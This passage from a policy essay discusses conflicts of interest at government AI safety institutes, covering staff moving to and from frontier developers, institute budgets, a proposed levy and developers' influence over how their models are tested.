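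The problem extends beyond testers. Chi Onwurah's letter to the AI minister in September 2026, which the House of Commons published, also discussed Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. ARIA does not test models, but the case shows how few people in Britain move between AI policy and the largest developers, and how senior some of them are.

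More money would help institutes keep staff, up to a point. UK AISI is now well funded by government standards, though its £80 million a year is tiny beside the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI. By comparison, Araujo and colleagues list €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office and C$50 million for Canada's institute. UK AISI's budget is also no longer far below the typical cost of an established safety regime. CAISI has very roughly a tenth of UK AISI's budget.

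No government is likely to match what a frontier developer can offer a leading researcher. A 0.01% charge on worldwide AI spending would raise £200 million a year, two and a half times UK AISI's budget, but a developer could still outbid the institute for any researcher it wanted. Britain could also collect the charge only from companies within its jurisdiction.

Companies can also influence the tests themselves. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating some of the most serious dangers, including loss of control, and that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop these methods "in conjunction with the firms being measured". A developer could in good faith recommend the test its staff know best, which might be one its models happen to pass. This influence would matter much more if the results had legal force than it does in a voluntary arrangement.

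Defenders of the institutes reply that this closeness also makes them effective, and the evidence supports them. UK AISI could test ChatGPT Agent as closely as it did only because OpenAI cooperated. Institute staff know how developers work partly because some of them used to work for one. Before joining the institutes, Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who joined the American institute, had worked at OpenAI. A rule against hiring anyone from a frontier developer would have excluded both. Araujo and colleagues describe the relationship as productively close but warn that it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

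The reply justifies daily contact with engineers and the freedom to hire people who understand the technology, but not letting an official negotiate a job with a company while testing its models, or letting a developer approve the test it has to pass. A government can forbid both of those practices and lose little access. Requiring officials to wait a year before joining a company they had tested is a harder choice, because it would deter some good candidates.

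The EU has a cheaper precaution against lenient testing. According to Axios, it bases its risk thresholds on peer-reviewed science, pushes researchers to publish their methods and wants several independent checks of a company's claims. Another laboratory could then run the same test and find out whether an institute had become too lenient. This only works for methods that are safe to publish. Outsiders would still have to trust the institute on classified tests, so rules on its staff's conflicts of interest matter most there.
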